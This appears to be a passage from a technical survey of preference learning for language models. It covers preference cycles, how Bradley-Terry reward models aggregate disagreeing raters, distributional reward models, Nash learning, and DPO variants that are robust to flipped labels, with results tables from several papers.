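This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with log λ as the score. Majority preferences across the whole population would never form a cycle. Cycles appear because a panel of raters, such as five people, is a noisy sample, and with enough responses some of its majority votes will contradict one another. A reward model that smoothed out those contradictions would be closer to the population's preferences than the votes are.

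How much cycles matter depends on how common they are and how large the majorities are. Only 0.8% of JEV's triads were circular, but that is enough to prevent any set of scores from matching all of its choices. If each response in a cycle of three beats the next by 51% to 49%, giving all three the same score is wrong by only one percentage point on each pair, compared with about 17 in Condorcet's example.

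Condorcet's problem is more serious if a real population contains several distinct rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found signs of this in data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. A mixture of three rankings described people's choices. The largest, with 59% of the weight, tended to protect children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, tended to protect doctors and executives. Different rankings don't always produce a majority cycle, though, because a group with 59% of the weight can outvote the others on every pair.

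### Cycles in AI judges' choices

AI judges are easier to test because researchers can ask them to compare every pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old and much weaker than current models, compare responses to AlpacaEval prompts. For each prompt, the judges compared each pair of responses from three models in both orders. The researchers averaged the two preference probabilities and counted any average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

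The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the judge's choices were non-transitive. In the columns marked "no ties", any probability above 0.5 counts as a win.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three far apart in quality | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One much better, two similar | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
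| Two similar, one much worse | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three similar | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models were similar, as one would expect if near-ties cause most inconsistencies. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could hardly distinguish the responses by quality.

The rates of 4–8% and 21–23% include more than true cycles. Xu and colleagues also counted a case as non-transitive if, for example, the judge called A and B a tie, called B and C a tie, but preferred A to C. A judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly can do this. If A scores 0.08 more than B, and B scores 0.08 more than C, the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.52, B to C with probability 0.52, and A to C with probability 0.54, so the first two comparisons count as ties and the third as a win. Without the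 tie rule, essentially only true cycles count as non-transitive, and neither judge's rate exceeded 3%.

Most of the remaining inconsistency seems to come from unstable choices. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the three similar models, 68 prompts were non-transitive under the tie rule. On 67 of them, the judge changed its preference in at least one pair when the order of the responses changed. The other was among the 217 prompts on which all its preferences were stable. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's criteria can also be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, but a single case is weak evidence for this.

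Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first made its preferences less dependent on order but raised the number of non-transitive cases from 68 to 153. A checklist of criteria reduced that number slightly, from 68 to 64.

Xu and colleagues also ranked 20 models by how often each beat the others across all prompts. With the order balanced and two calls for each order, there were no cycles between whole models. With a random order and a single call, one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The balanced result is reassuring for leaderboards but less relevant to preference data, because reward models train on choices between individual responses, where inconsistencies don't average out in the same way.

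In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report similar rates for two 2024 models that judged responses from UltraFeedback. The models' overall preferences were intransitive in 10.8% of cases for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B. When the models judged only how well the responses followed instructions, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%. These figures also include cases where the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not clearly prefer A to C, so true cycles may be rarer.

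Chawla and colleagues tested seven newer open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models repeatedly compared 50 items of four kinds: jokes, people in Moral Machine dilemmas, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. The researchers varied the wording and order of the questions, then measured how far the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity. In nearly every case, the departure was larger than a single score per item plus independent noise could explain, even when they held the wording and order constant.

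One proposal is that a model's choices come from several transitive rankings, as the votes do in Condorcet's example. Each time the model answers, one of these rankings determines the choice. On most combinations of model and task, a mixture of rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single one. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, seemed to have two rankings that placed Denver third by population among the 50 cities and another, with more weight, that placed it 41st. Some models needed only one ranking. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking for every task except jokes, where it had about three.

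Strong stochastic transitivity is a demanding standard, and many of these departures from it would not be cycles. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between related comparisons could produce the same pattern as several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models. Their items were also not responses to prompts. If the several-rankings explanation does apply to AI judges, a single label would reflect whichever ranking applied that time, and asking once per pair would hide the others.

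### Why most preference data cannot reveal cycles

A cycle can appear only if the comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, which takes at least three responses to the same prompt. Many datasets have just two responses per prompt, so they cannot contain cycles, whatever the raters' preferences are. Each response appears in only one pair, and a developer could fit every majority label by giving each winner a score of 1 and each loser a score of 0.

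Collecting more responses per prompt doesn't help detect cycles if the format imposes an order. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several replies at once, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. UltraFeedback's pairs are derived from scores, which can't produce a cycle either. In the five-country survey behind Community Alignment, each person picked the best of four responses but didn't compare the other three with each other. The same people might have produced cycles if they had judged the responses in separate pairs. Pooling several people's rankings can still reveal a majority cycle, but only if they ranked the same responses.

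Ranking several responses at once can also introduce another inconsistency, in which the order of two responses depends on what else is in the list. Tripathi and colleagues had the two Llama judges rank two responses, A and B, alongside a third, which was either C or D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7–17% of cases, depending on the judge and on where the third response appeared, even though each ranking was transitive.

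The studies of individuals discussed here used gambles. None asked people to compare every pair among three or more model responses to the same prompt, so their estimates of how often cycles occur can't be applied directly to preference labels.

Researchers could measure cycles directly by having each rater compare every pair among four responses to a prompt, which takes six comparisons and gives four triads, and then repeat the task a few days later. The repetition matters because error alone could produce many cycles. At an error rate of 20%, the highest suggested by the small study of ChatGPT users described earlier, up to 16% of triads would be circular even if every rater had a perfectly consistent ranking. A higher share of circular triads, or the same rater repeating the same cycle in the same direction, would be better evidence of preferences that a single score cannot represent.

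## What one score learns from raters who differ

The Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses in Condorcet's cycle the same score. When raters differ but their majority preferences don't form a cycle, the response with the highest score is not always the one that most raters prefer.

### A majority favourite that comes second

Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Every label matches the rater's ranking, and the developer collects the same number of labels for each pair.

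| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Bradley-Terry prediction after training |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, so there is no cycle. But A's average win rate is 0.55, while B's is (0.45 + 1) / 2 = 0.725 and C's is 0.225. The Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score, 0.53 above A, and puts C 0.99 below A. A language model trained to maximise this score would learn to write B, although 55% of raters prefer A to B.

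This happens because three scores have only two independent differences between them, which is too few to match all three percentages. Training settles on the scores for which each response's predicted wins add up to its observed wins:

Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j P(i over j)

B's predicted win rates are 0.63 against A and 0.82 against C, which add up to the observed total of 1.45. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the responses by average win rate.

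Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in general in *Distributional Preference Learning* and connect it to the Borda count, a voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Here B averages 1.45 points, A 1.10 and C 0.45, exactly twice their average win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any response any score, and pairs sampled uniformly.

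DPO fits the same formula, so under the same assumptions its implied rewards follow the same order. The trained model's probabilities also depend on how likely each response was under the starting model.

### Why the choice of pairs matters

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry loss is, apart from a constant, a weighted average of the model's error on each pair. The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, and the weight is how often the pair appears in the data. Developers rarely sample pairs uniformly, so when no set of scores fits every pair, the model fits the common pairs best.

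If both responses in each pair come independently from the same language model, a response's score depends on how often it beats that model's typical output. In the example, let c be the share of outputs that are C. Then

A's win rate − B's win rate = 0.05 − 0.5c

B scores higher than A if C makes up more than 10% of the outputs, and lower if C makes up less. A developer could therefore reverse the order of A and B by switching to a model that rarely writes C, even though no rater ranks C first and no rater's preferences have changed.

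DPO's result also depends on how pairs are sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single best solution for a given starting model, set of preference probabilities and way of sampling pairs, although that solution generally has no explicit formula.

### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less. That is slightly more convenient for most users, but some low-income students may not find out how they could afford college.

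A comparison records which response a rater prefers but not by how much. Suppose the 55% in the earlier example value A at 10 and B at 2, while the 45% value A at 0 and B at 5. A then has the higher average value, 5.5 against 3.35. If the 55% valued A at only 3, its average would fall to 1.65 and B would have the higher average. The raters would give the same labels in both cases, provided they always choose the response they value more.

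Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from the comparisons of raters who differ, even with unlimited data. The Bradley-Terry order matches the order of averages if hidden context affects every response in the same random way, as simple rater error might. It can fail to match when particular responses matter much more to some people than to others. *The Sign Estimator* reaches the related conclusion that standard training can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

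The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55% falsely ranked B last, its average win rate would fall to 0.45 and A would get the highest score.

### Reward models on pairs that divide raters

Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models handle the diverging pairs they had found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, using either the majority label for each pair or every rater's label as a separate training example. They then tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

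On pairs where raters agreed, the Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its preferred response an average win probability of 0.79. Training on every label lowered this to 0.67. Both models favoured one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58. These averages can't fall below 0.5, because they use the probability of whichever response the model preferred.

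Models trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings showed a similar pattern. With combined labels, the average gap between the predicted ratings of the two responses was 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.22 on diverging pairs. It was 1.34 on pairs where raters had significant preferences in both directions, so the strongest disagreements did not narrow the gap further.

Keeping every label is the simplest alternative to majority labels. The developer must collect several labels per pair and store each one. In these tests, keeping every label made the Bradley-Terry models less confident overall, but no better at identifying pairs on which people would disagree. The models' accuracy at predicting individual raters' choices fell slightly, from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2.

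Keeping every label can also change which response gets the highest score. In the earlier example, if a developer used majority labels from a large panel, A would beat B and C every time and score highest. If the developer kept every label, B would score highest. Taking a majority vote before training therefore removes noise but also replaces the Borda count with majority rule on each pair.

### Rewards with a spread

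A single-score model can represent an uncertain comparison only by giving the two responses similar scores. It therefore can't distinguish a pair where raters have no preference from one where they have strong but opposing preferences. A distributional reward model can, because it predicts a range of rewards for each response.

Zhang and colleagues propose a version in which each response has a mean reward and a variance. The difference between two responses' rewards then has its own distribution, which they divide into labels. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares of each label match the raters' labels.

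Suppose two responses have the same mean reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will judge them tied. If the standard deviation is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will judge them tied and about 23% will have a significant preference in each direction.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the models detected diverging pairs. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

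| Reward model | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over the five ratings | not tested | 0.648 |

The best distributional model on each dataset had an AUROC about 0.16 higher than the best Bradley-Terry model. Part of that gain comes from the Bradley-Terry models doing worse than guessing, and the distributional models, at 0.615 and 0.648, still make many mistakes. The mean-and-variance model predicted raters' choices as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models, while the model that predicted all five ratings was about two points less accurate.

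Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier built distributional models that need only one label per pair. They tested the models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The models had no information about which criterion each rater had used. The researchers calculated r², the share of variation in reward that the responses explain, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone, but only 0.53 on the two combined.

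They also tested whether the spread could help with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model did so for 32.1%, but this fell to 13.4% when the researchers scored each response at the 1st percentile of its predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on either reward model, so these figures describe only the reward models' preferences.

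On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the earlier mean-and-variance method was worse than the new one at detecting disagreement between raters and predicting their choices. This comparison supports collecting several labels per pair and recording ties and strength of preference, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs or handling them separately during RLHF, but they did not train a language model this way. Ranking responses by the bottom of their range favours answers that few people strongly dislike. This is a value judgement, and it may be better suited to safety than to fiction.

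### Finding groups of raters

A developer who wants to serve different groups has to find out whether they exist. As in the earlier case of the polite reply, anonymous labels can't separate raters who waver from raters who firmly disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that raters consider the responses equal but can't say so in the interface. Wavering calls for less noise, firm disagreement perhaps for personalisation, and hidden ties for a tie option or a better question. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't distinguish these cases, but repeated labels from the same rater can measure lasting disagreement, as in the hate-speech experiment, and an option to abstain can measure how many people have no preference.

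Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. With 512 anonymous labels per pair, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 labels with an option to abstain, it reliably picked the right one of the three ways of handling disagreement. Real datasets usually have no more than five labels per pair, so a developer would have to combine evidence from many pairs and assume that the same people disagree for the same reasons on all of them.

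#### Why a choice of three helps

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that combining pairs from different raters can hide groups with opposing preferences. Suppose half of all raters like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. Every pair will then split 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about length. If each rater labels only one pair, even infinitely many raters can't reveal the two groups.

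Asking each rater to choose the best of three responses can distinguish opposed preferences from indifference. Suppose one group of raters gives a long answer a score of 2, a medium one 0 and a short one −2, while a second group of the same size gives the reverse scores. Under the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to three options, the first group chooses the long answer 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%. Across both groups, the long and short answers each get about 44% of choices and the medium one 12%. If nobody cared about length, each answer would get a third.

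The general proof uses an earlier result from econometrics. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that raters' tastes don't affect which responses they see. Under these assumptions, and with unlimited raters, it is enough for each rater to choose once among three responses. Having each rater label many pairs can also work if the developer knows which labels came from the same person. But the number of varied pairs each rater must label grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model could have a very large number of features.

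*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, without information about the raters, no method that minimises a total loss over the labels, as RLHF and DPO do, can reliably estimate how much reward differences vary across raters.

#### Training a model for each group

Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which finds groups of raters and trains a model for each. It starts with several copies of a language model and repeats two steps. First, it estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each group, based on how well that group's model predicts the rater's choices. Then it trains each model with DPO, giving more weight to raters who probably belong to its group.

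In one test, each simulated rater had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made a single choice. The table shows how accurately the best model for each personality predicted the choices of raters with that personality.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
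| EM-DPO, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Results for the two opposed groups improved when raters chose among three options, but were still far below those with known groups. A second test used opinion polls to simulate raters from four countries, with 32 questions per rater. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan, and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Neither test used real people's choices between chatbot responses.

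*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this approach to moving from an election with one winner to one with several. The developer still has to choose the number of groups and find out which group a new user belongs to. A developer who will release only one model also has to decide how to weigh the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest minimising the largest loss that any group suffers compared with having its own model. In the country test, this reduced the largest loss from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73.

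### Nash learning from human feedback

Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback as a way to avoid single scores. A preference model takes two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Two language models then compete in a game to produce the response that the preference model predicts people will prefer. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither language model can do better by changing only its own strategy. The method needs only ordinary preference pairs, without information about individual raters.

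In the example with the 55% and 45% groups, a model at equilibrium always writes A, because A beats both alternatives. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), one method of this kind, shows how this result comes to differ from the Bradley-Terry one. In each round, SPPO raises the probability of responses that do well against the model's current outputs, so the opponents change as the model learns. If the model starts by writing A, B and C equally often, B gains most at first because it always beats C. Once C falls below 10% of outputs, the same threshold as before, A gains faster than B, and eventually the model writes almost nothing but A.

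Liu and colleagues prove that, with no ties and almost no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the equilibrium includes several responses only if no single response beats all the others. In Condorcet's example, the model would write each response a third of the time. The size of the minority makes no difference, although they describe the result as preserving minority preferences. In the 55–45 example, one response wins overall, so the 45% always get their last choice.

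They also prove that an overall winner becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three raters and n responses, the probability of one falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Like their result on cycles, this applies to majority votes in a panel of fixed size, not to the preferences of a large population.

The test results don't isolate the benefit of Nash learning. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used SPPO to train Gemma-2-9B-it, a 2024 model, and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 38.4% to 48.8%. But the preferences came from a Bradley-Terry model, which can't represent cycles, so the gain can't have come from handling cycles. The researchers also didn't compare SPPO with ordinary RLHF.

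### General preference models

Reading every pair of responses together takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates. A general preference model (GPM) instead represents each response as a short vector and calculates preferences from the vectors. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds of preferring one to another depend on the sine of the angle between them. Three equally spaced points form a cycle in which each response is preferred to the next.

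But no fourth point on the circle can beat all three, because a point beats only those within the half-circle on one side of it. Longer vectors can represent such an overall winner, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length there are cycles for which this fails. They therefore add an ordinary score r to the vector v:

log-odds of A over B = (r_A − r_B) + cyclic term(v_A, v_B)

The first part is the Bradley-Terry model, which is transitive, and the second part can represent cycles. If one response is better than all the others, a high enough r ensures that it wins, whatever the second part predicts.

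To test this, the researchers built artificial preferences from UltraFeedback in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. Both the GPM and the combined model first reached about 75% accuracy, which is what a model gets by recognising the winner and guessing the three comparisons within the cycle. The combined model reached that level sooner and finished more accurate. The simplest GPM failed to learn the cycle.

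The gains were smaller on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick out good responses from several candidates.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Best GPM | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Best combined model | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The combined model beat the best alternative by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. Minor design choices had effects of similar size. For example, removing a limit on vector length from one of the Llama models raised its accuracy by 0.58 points. The benchmark also doesn't test for cycles, so even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the model had learned cycles in human preferences.

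The size of the cyclic part doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are. The split requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ordinary ranking.

They also used the combined model to train a language model with a modified form of SPPO that emphasises the transitive part early on. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts scored here by an AI judge, was 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for SPPO with Bradley-Terry preferences. The cyclic part has no weight in the first round of training and only 42% of its full weight in the third and final round, so cycles may have contributed little to the improvement.

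Like Nash learning, these models need only preference pairs, but they can learn a real cycle directly only if the data include comparisons that form a loop among at least three responses. Even then, they can't show whether the cycle came from one person's inconsistent choices or from groups who want different things.

### Whose preferences the model serves

Even with better models of disagreement, the developer still has to decide whose preferences should count and how much. In the 55–45 example, the main options lead to different results.

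| Approach | Response | The 55% get | The 45% get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate (Bradley-Terry, every label, pairs sampled equally) | B | Second choice | First choice |
| Majority rule (majority labels or Nash learning) | A | First choice | Last choice |
| Highest average value | A or B | Depends on strength of preference | Depends on strength of preference |
| Personalisation | A for one group, B for the other | First choice | First choice |

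Average win rate favours compromise, so nobody gets their last choice here, but most people get a response they like less than A. Majority rule gives more people their first choice and the rest their last. Averaging by value can protect a minority with a lot at stake, such as the low-income students who need to know about grants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* recommends this approach for a single model and shows that feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the best such model. The approach also requires the developer to put different people's rewards on a common scale, so that the strength of their preferences can be compared.

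Personalisation looks best in the table because everyone gets their first choice. It works well for matters of taste, such as response length, provided the developer can learn what each user wants. But if a user asks for help harming someone else, other people's preferences matter too, and the developer again has to decide whose preferences take priority.

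## What wrong labels do to reward models and DPO

Developers have to weigh groups against each other even when every label accurately reports what a rater prefers, and many labels don't. A rater may click the wrong button, skim a long answer, or pick the more confident response when asked for the more accurate one. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors tend to favor the same kind of response.

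### Random flips

Suppose raters prefer response A to B with probability P, and each label then has a chance e of being reversed, whatever the responses are like. A ends up "chosen" if the rater prefers it and the label survives, or if the rater prefers B and the label flips:

observed P = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

If the polite reply beats the rude one 80% of the time but 20% of labels flip, it wins only 68% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. As long as the flip rate e is below 0.5, the observed probability stays on the same side of 0.5 as the true one, so a reward model with enough labels still gives the polite reply the higher score.

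Flips compress strong preferences most. With a flip rate of e = 0.2, the observed probability can't exceed 0.8, so a preference that raters express 99.9% of the time shrinks from a score gap of 6.9 to 1.38. Because the gaps shrink unevenly, scores can no longer fit every pair exactly, even if the Bradley-Terry model described the raters perfectly. The responses keep their order if the developer samples all pairs equally, because flips turn each average win rate w into e + (1 − 2e)w, which leaves the Borda order unchanged.

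Smaller gaps affect the trained language model much as a larger β would. With β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the polite reply over the rude one by about a million if no labels are flipped, and by about 1,900 if 20% are.

Random flips do harm mainly by increasing the amount of data that training needs. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that, in a simplified model, a version of DPO that corrects for flips needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels, where e is the flip rate. It needs 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, and 25 times at 40%.

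### A bias that raters share

Now suppose that no labels flip at random, but all the raters lean towards longer responses. Let L be a response's length in hundreds of words and b the strength of the bias:

log-odds of choosing A over B = (r_A − r_B) + b × (L_A − L_B)

If b = 1 and the rude reply is 200 words longer, the gap falls from 1.39 to −0.61. Raters now choose the polite reply only 35% of the time. Collecting more labels has opposite effects in the two cases:

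| Labels on the pair | Majority favours the polite reply, 20% random flips | Majority favours the polite reply, shared length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 35% |
| 5 | 81% | 24% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | about 0.1% |

Nobody collects a hundred labels on every pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating an evenly split preference to within 10 percentage points takes 97 labels, which they consider unaffordable. But a reward model pools evidence from many similar pairs, so a large dataset with one label per pair has much the same effect as many labels on each pair.

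The bias is also hard to detect from the labels. The formula can be rearranged to give each response a single score, r + bL, so the Bradley-Terry model fits the biased labels perfectly. More data only makes the estimate of the biased score more precise. With 100 labels on the pair, the margin of error around the estimated gap of −0.61 is about 0.41, and with 10,000 it is about 0.04. The true gap of 1.39 is far outside both ranges.

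A dataset with this bias may contain few wrong labels. If the polite reply were the one with 200 extra words, the bias would help it, and raters would choose it 97% of the time. But the language model learns from the score, not the share of correct labels. With β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a response by e^10, or about 22,000, for every extra hundred words, even on prompts where a short answer would be better.

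### How much noise costs

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels in 2024. They trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful replies in conversations. The model had only 770 million parameters, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

To know which labels were wrong, the researchers needed a standard of truth. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human labels and treated its scores as correct, calling it the "gold" reward. The small model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled each pair using the gold reward, with one of three kinds of noise:

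- Random noise reversed every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise drew labels from a Bradley-Terry formula, so errors fell mostly on pairs with similar scores.
- Gaussian noise added a separate random error to each response's score before comparing them.

After DPO training, they measured the trained model's win rate, which is how often its response got a higher gold reward than the starting model's. At the same error rate, all three kinds of noise did similar damage. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. One would expect this acceleration, because the amount of data required quadruples between 40% and 45% noise. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half the time.

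Later papers often cite only the larger loss. *ROPO* (2024) and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) both report that 10% more noise can reduce the win rate by 30%, but neither mentions that this happened only at very high noise levels. Most real datasets probably have less noise. Even the 63% agreement in Anthropic's early data implies that about 25% of labels are wrong, if raters share a standard and make independent mistakes.

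The experiment also can't show what a shared bias would do, because none of the three kinds of noise favoured a feature such as length. If the human labels behind the gold reward favoured long answers, the gold reward would score long answers higher, and a model that learned the same preference would get a higher win rate.

Gao and colleagues then tried to limit the damage. Stronger regularisation, including a larger β, generally didn't help. Keeping only pairs with a large gap in gold reward helped with stochastic and Gaussian noise, even when it removed more than half the data. It didn't help with random noise, which is as common among clear pairs as among close ones. A developer would have to estimate these gaps, because real data doesn't have a gold reward.

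### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Other researchers changed the DPO loss. Let ℓ be the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label and ℓ′ the loss for the reversed label.

#### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It applies label smoothing, a standard technique in machine learning, by treating every label as having a chance e of being wrong:

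cDPO loss = (1 − e)ℓ + eℓ′

When a pair has only one label, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, so a single wrong label can keep widening the gap. The cDPO loss is lowest at a finite gap, which is 1.39 for e = 0.2.

But cDPO shrinks the gap a second time instead of undoing the effect of flips. In the example with 20% flips, ordinary DPO learns a gap of 0.75 instead of 1.39, and cDPO learns a gap of 0.44.

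#### The corrected loss

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [(1 − e)ℓ − eℓ′] / (1 − 2e)

For e = 0.2, the rDPO loss is 1.33ℓ − 0.33ℓ′. When 80% of labels are right and 20% are wrong, the reversed terms cancel on average, leaving exactly the loss that clean labels would have given. With enough data, rDPO therefore recovers the true gap of 1.39.

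rDPO corrects for flipped labels only on average. On a pair whose label has flipped, it pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than DPO does. The loss on a single label also has no minimum, because the −0.33ℓ′ term keeps falling as the gap widens. A model that can memorise individual pairs may therefore still overfit.

In one test, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from data with 40% of the labels flipped. The average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. They knew the flip rate because they had chosen it, but a developer with real data has to guess or tune it.

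#### Dr. DPO and UDPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid estimating a flip rate. Their method, Dr. DPO, combines the losses of all the pairs as follows:

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log [average of exp(−ℓ/β′)]

This method gives less weight to labels that the model assigns a low probability. Suppose the model predicts that the polite reply will win 80% of the time. With β′ = 1, a label favouring the polite reply gets four times the weight of one favouring the rude reply. With β′ = 0.5, it gets 16 times the weight. As β′ becomes very large, the method approaches ordinary DPO. A drawback is that a label the model assigns a low probability may be correct and useful for training.

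Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, put the flip formula inside the loss. If p is the probability that DPO's formula gives to the recorded label, their unbiased DPO (UDPO) loss is, apart from a constant,

UDPO loss = −log [e + (1 − 2e)p]

With enough data, UDPO learns the same gap as rDPO. But a label to which the model gives almost zero probability hardly affects training, because the loss treats it as flipped.

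None of these losses accounts for some raters being more reliable than others, though *RE-PO* criticises standard training for treating all labels as equally reliable.

### Tests of the robust losses

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published a comparison of these methods and IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap on every pair. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, on Anthropic's helpfulness data and the Reddit summaries, with none, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5 judged whether each trained model's response was better than the starting model's.

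The table gives the win rate averaged over both models and both datasets.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77% | 70% | 60% |
| cDPO | 74% | 68% | 60% |
| IPO | 81% | 79% | 70% |
| rDPO | 84% | 80% | 75% |
| Dr. DPO | 85% | 83% | 76% |
| UDPO | 86% | 85% | 77% |

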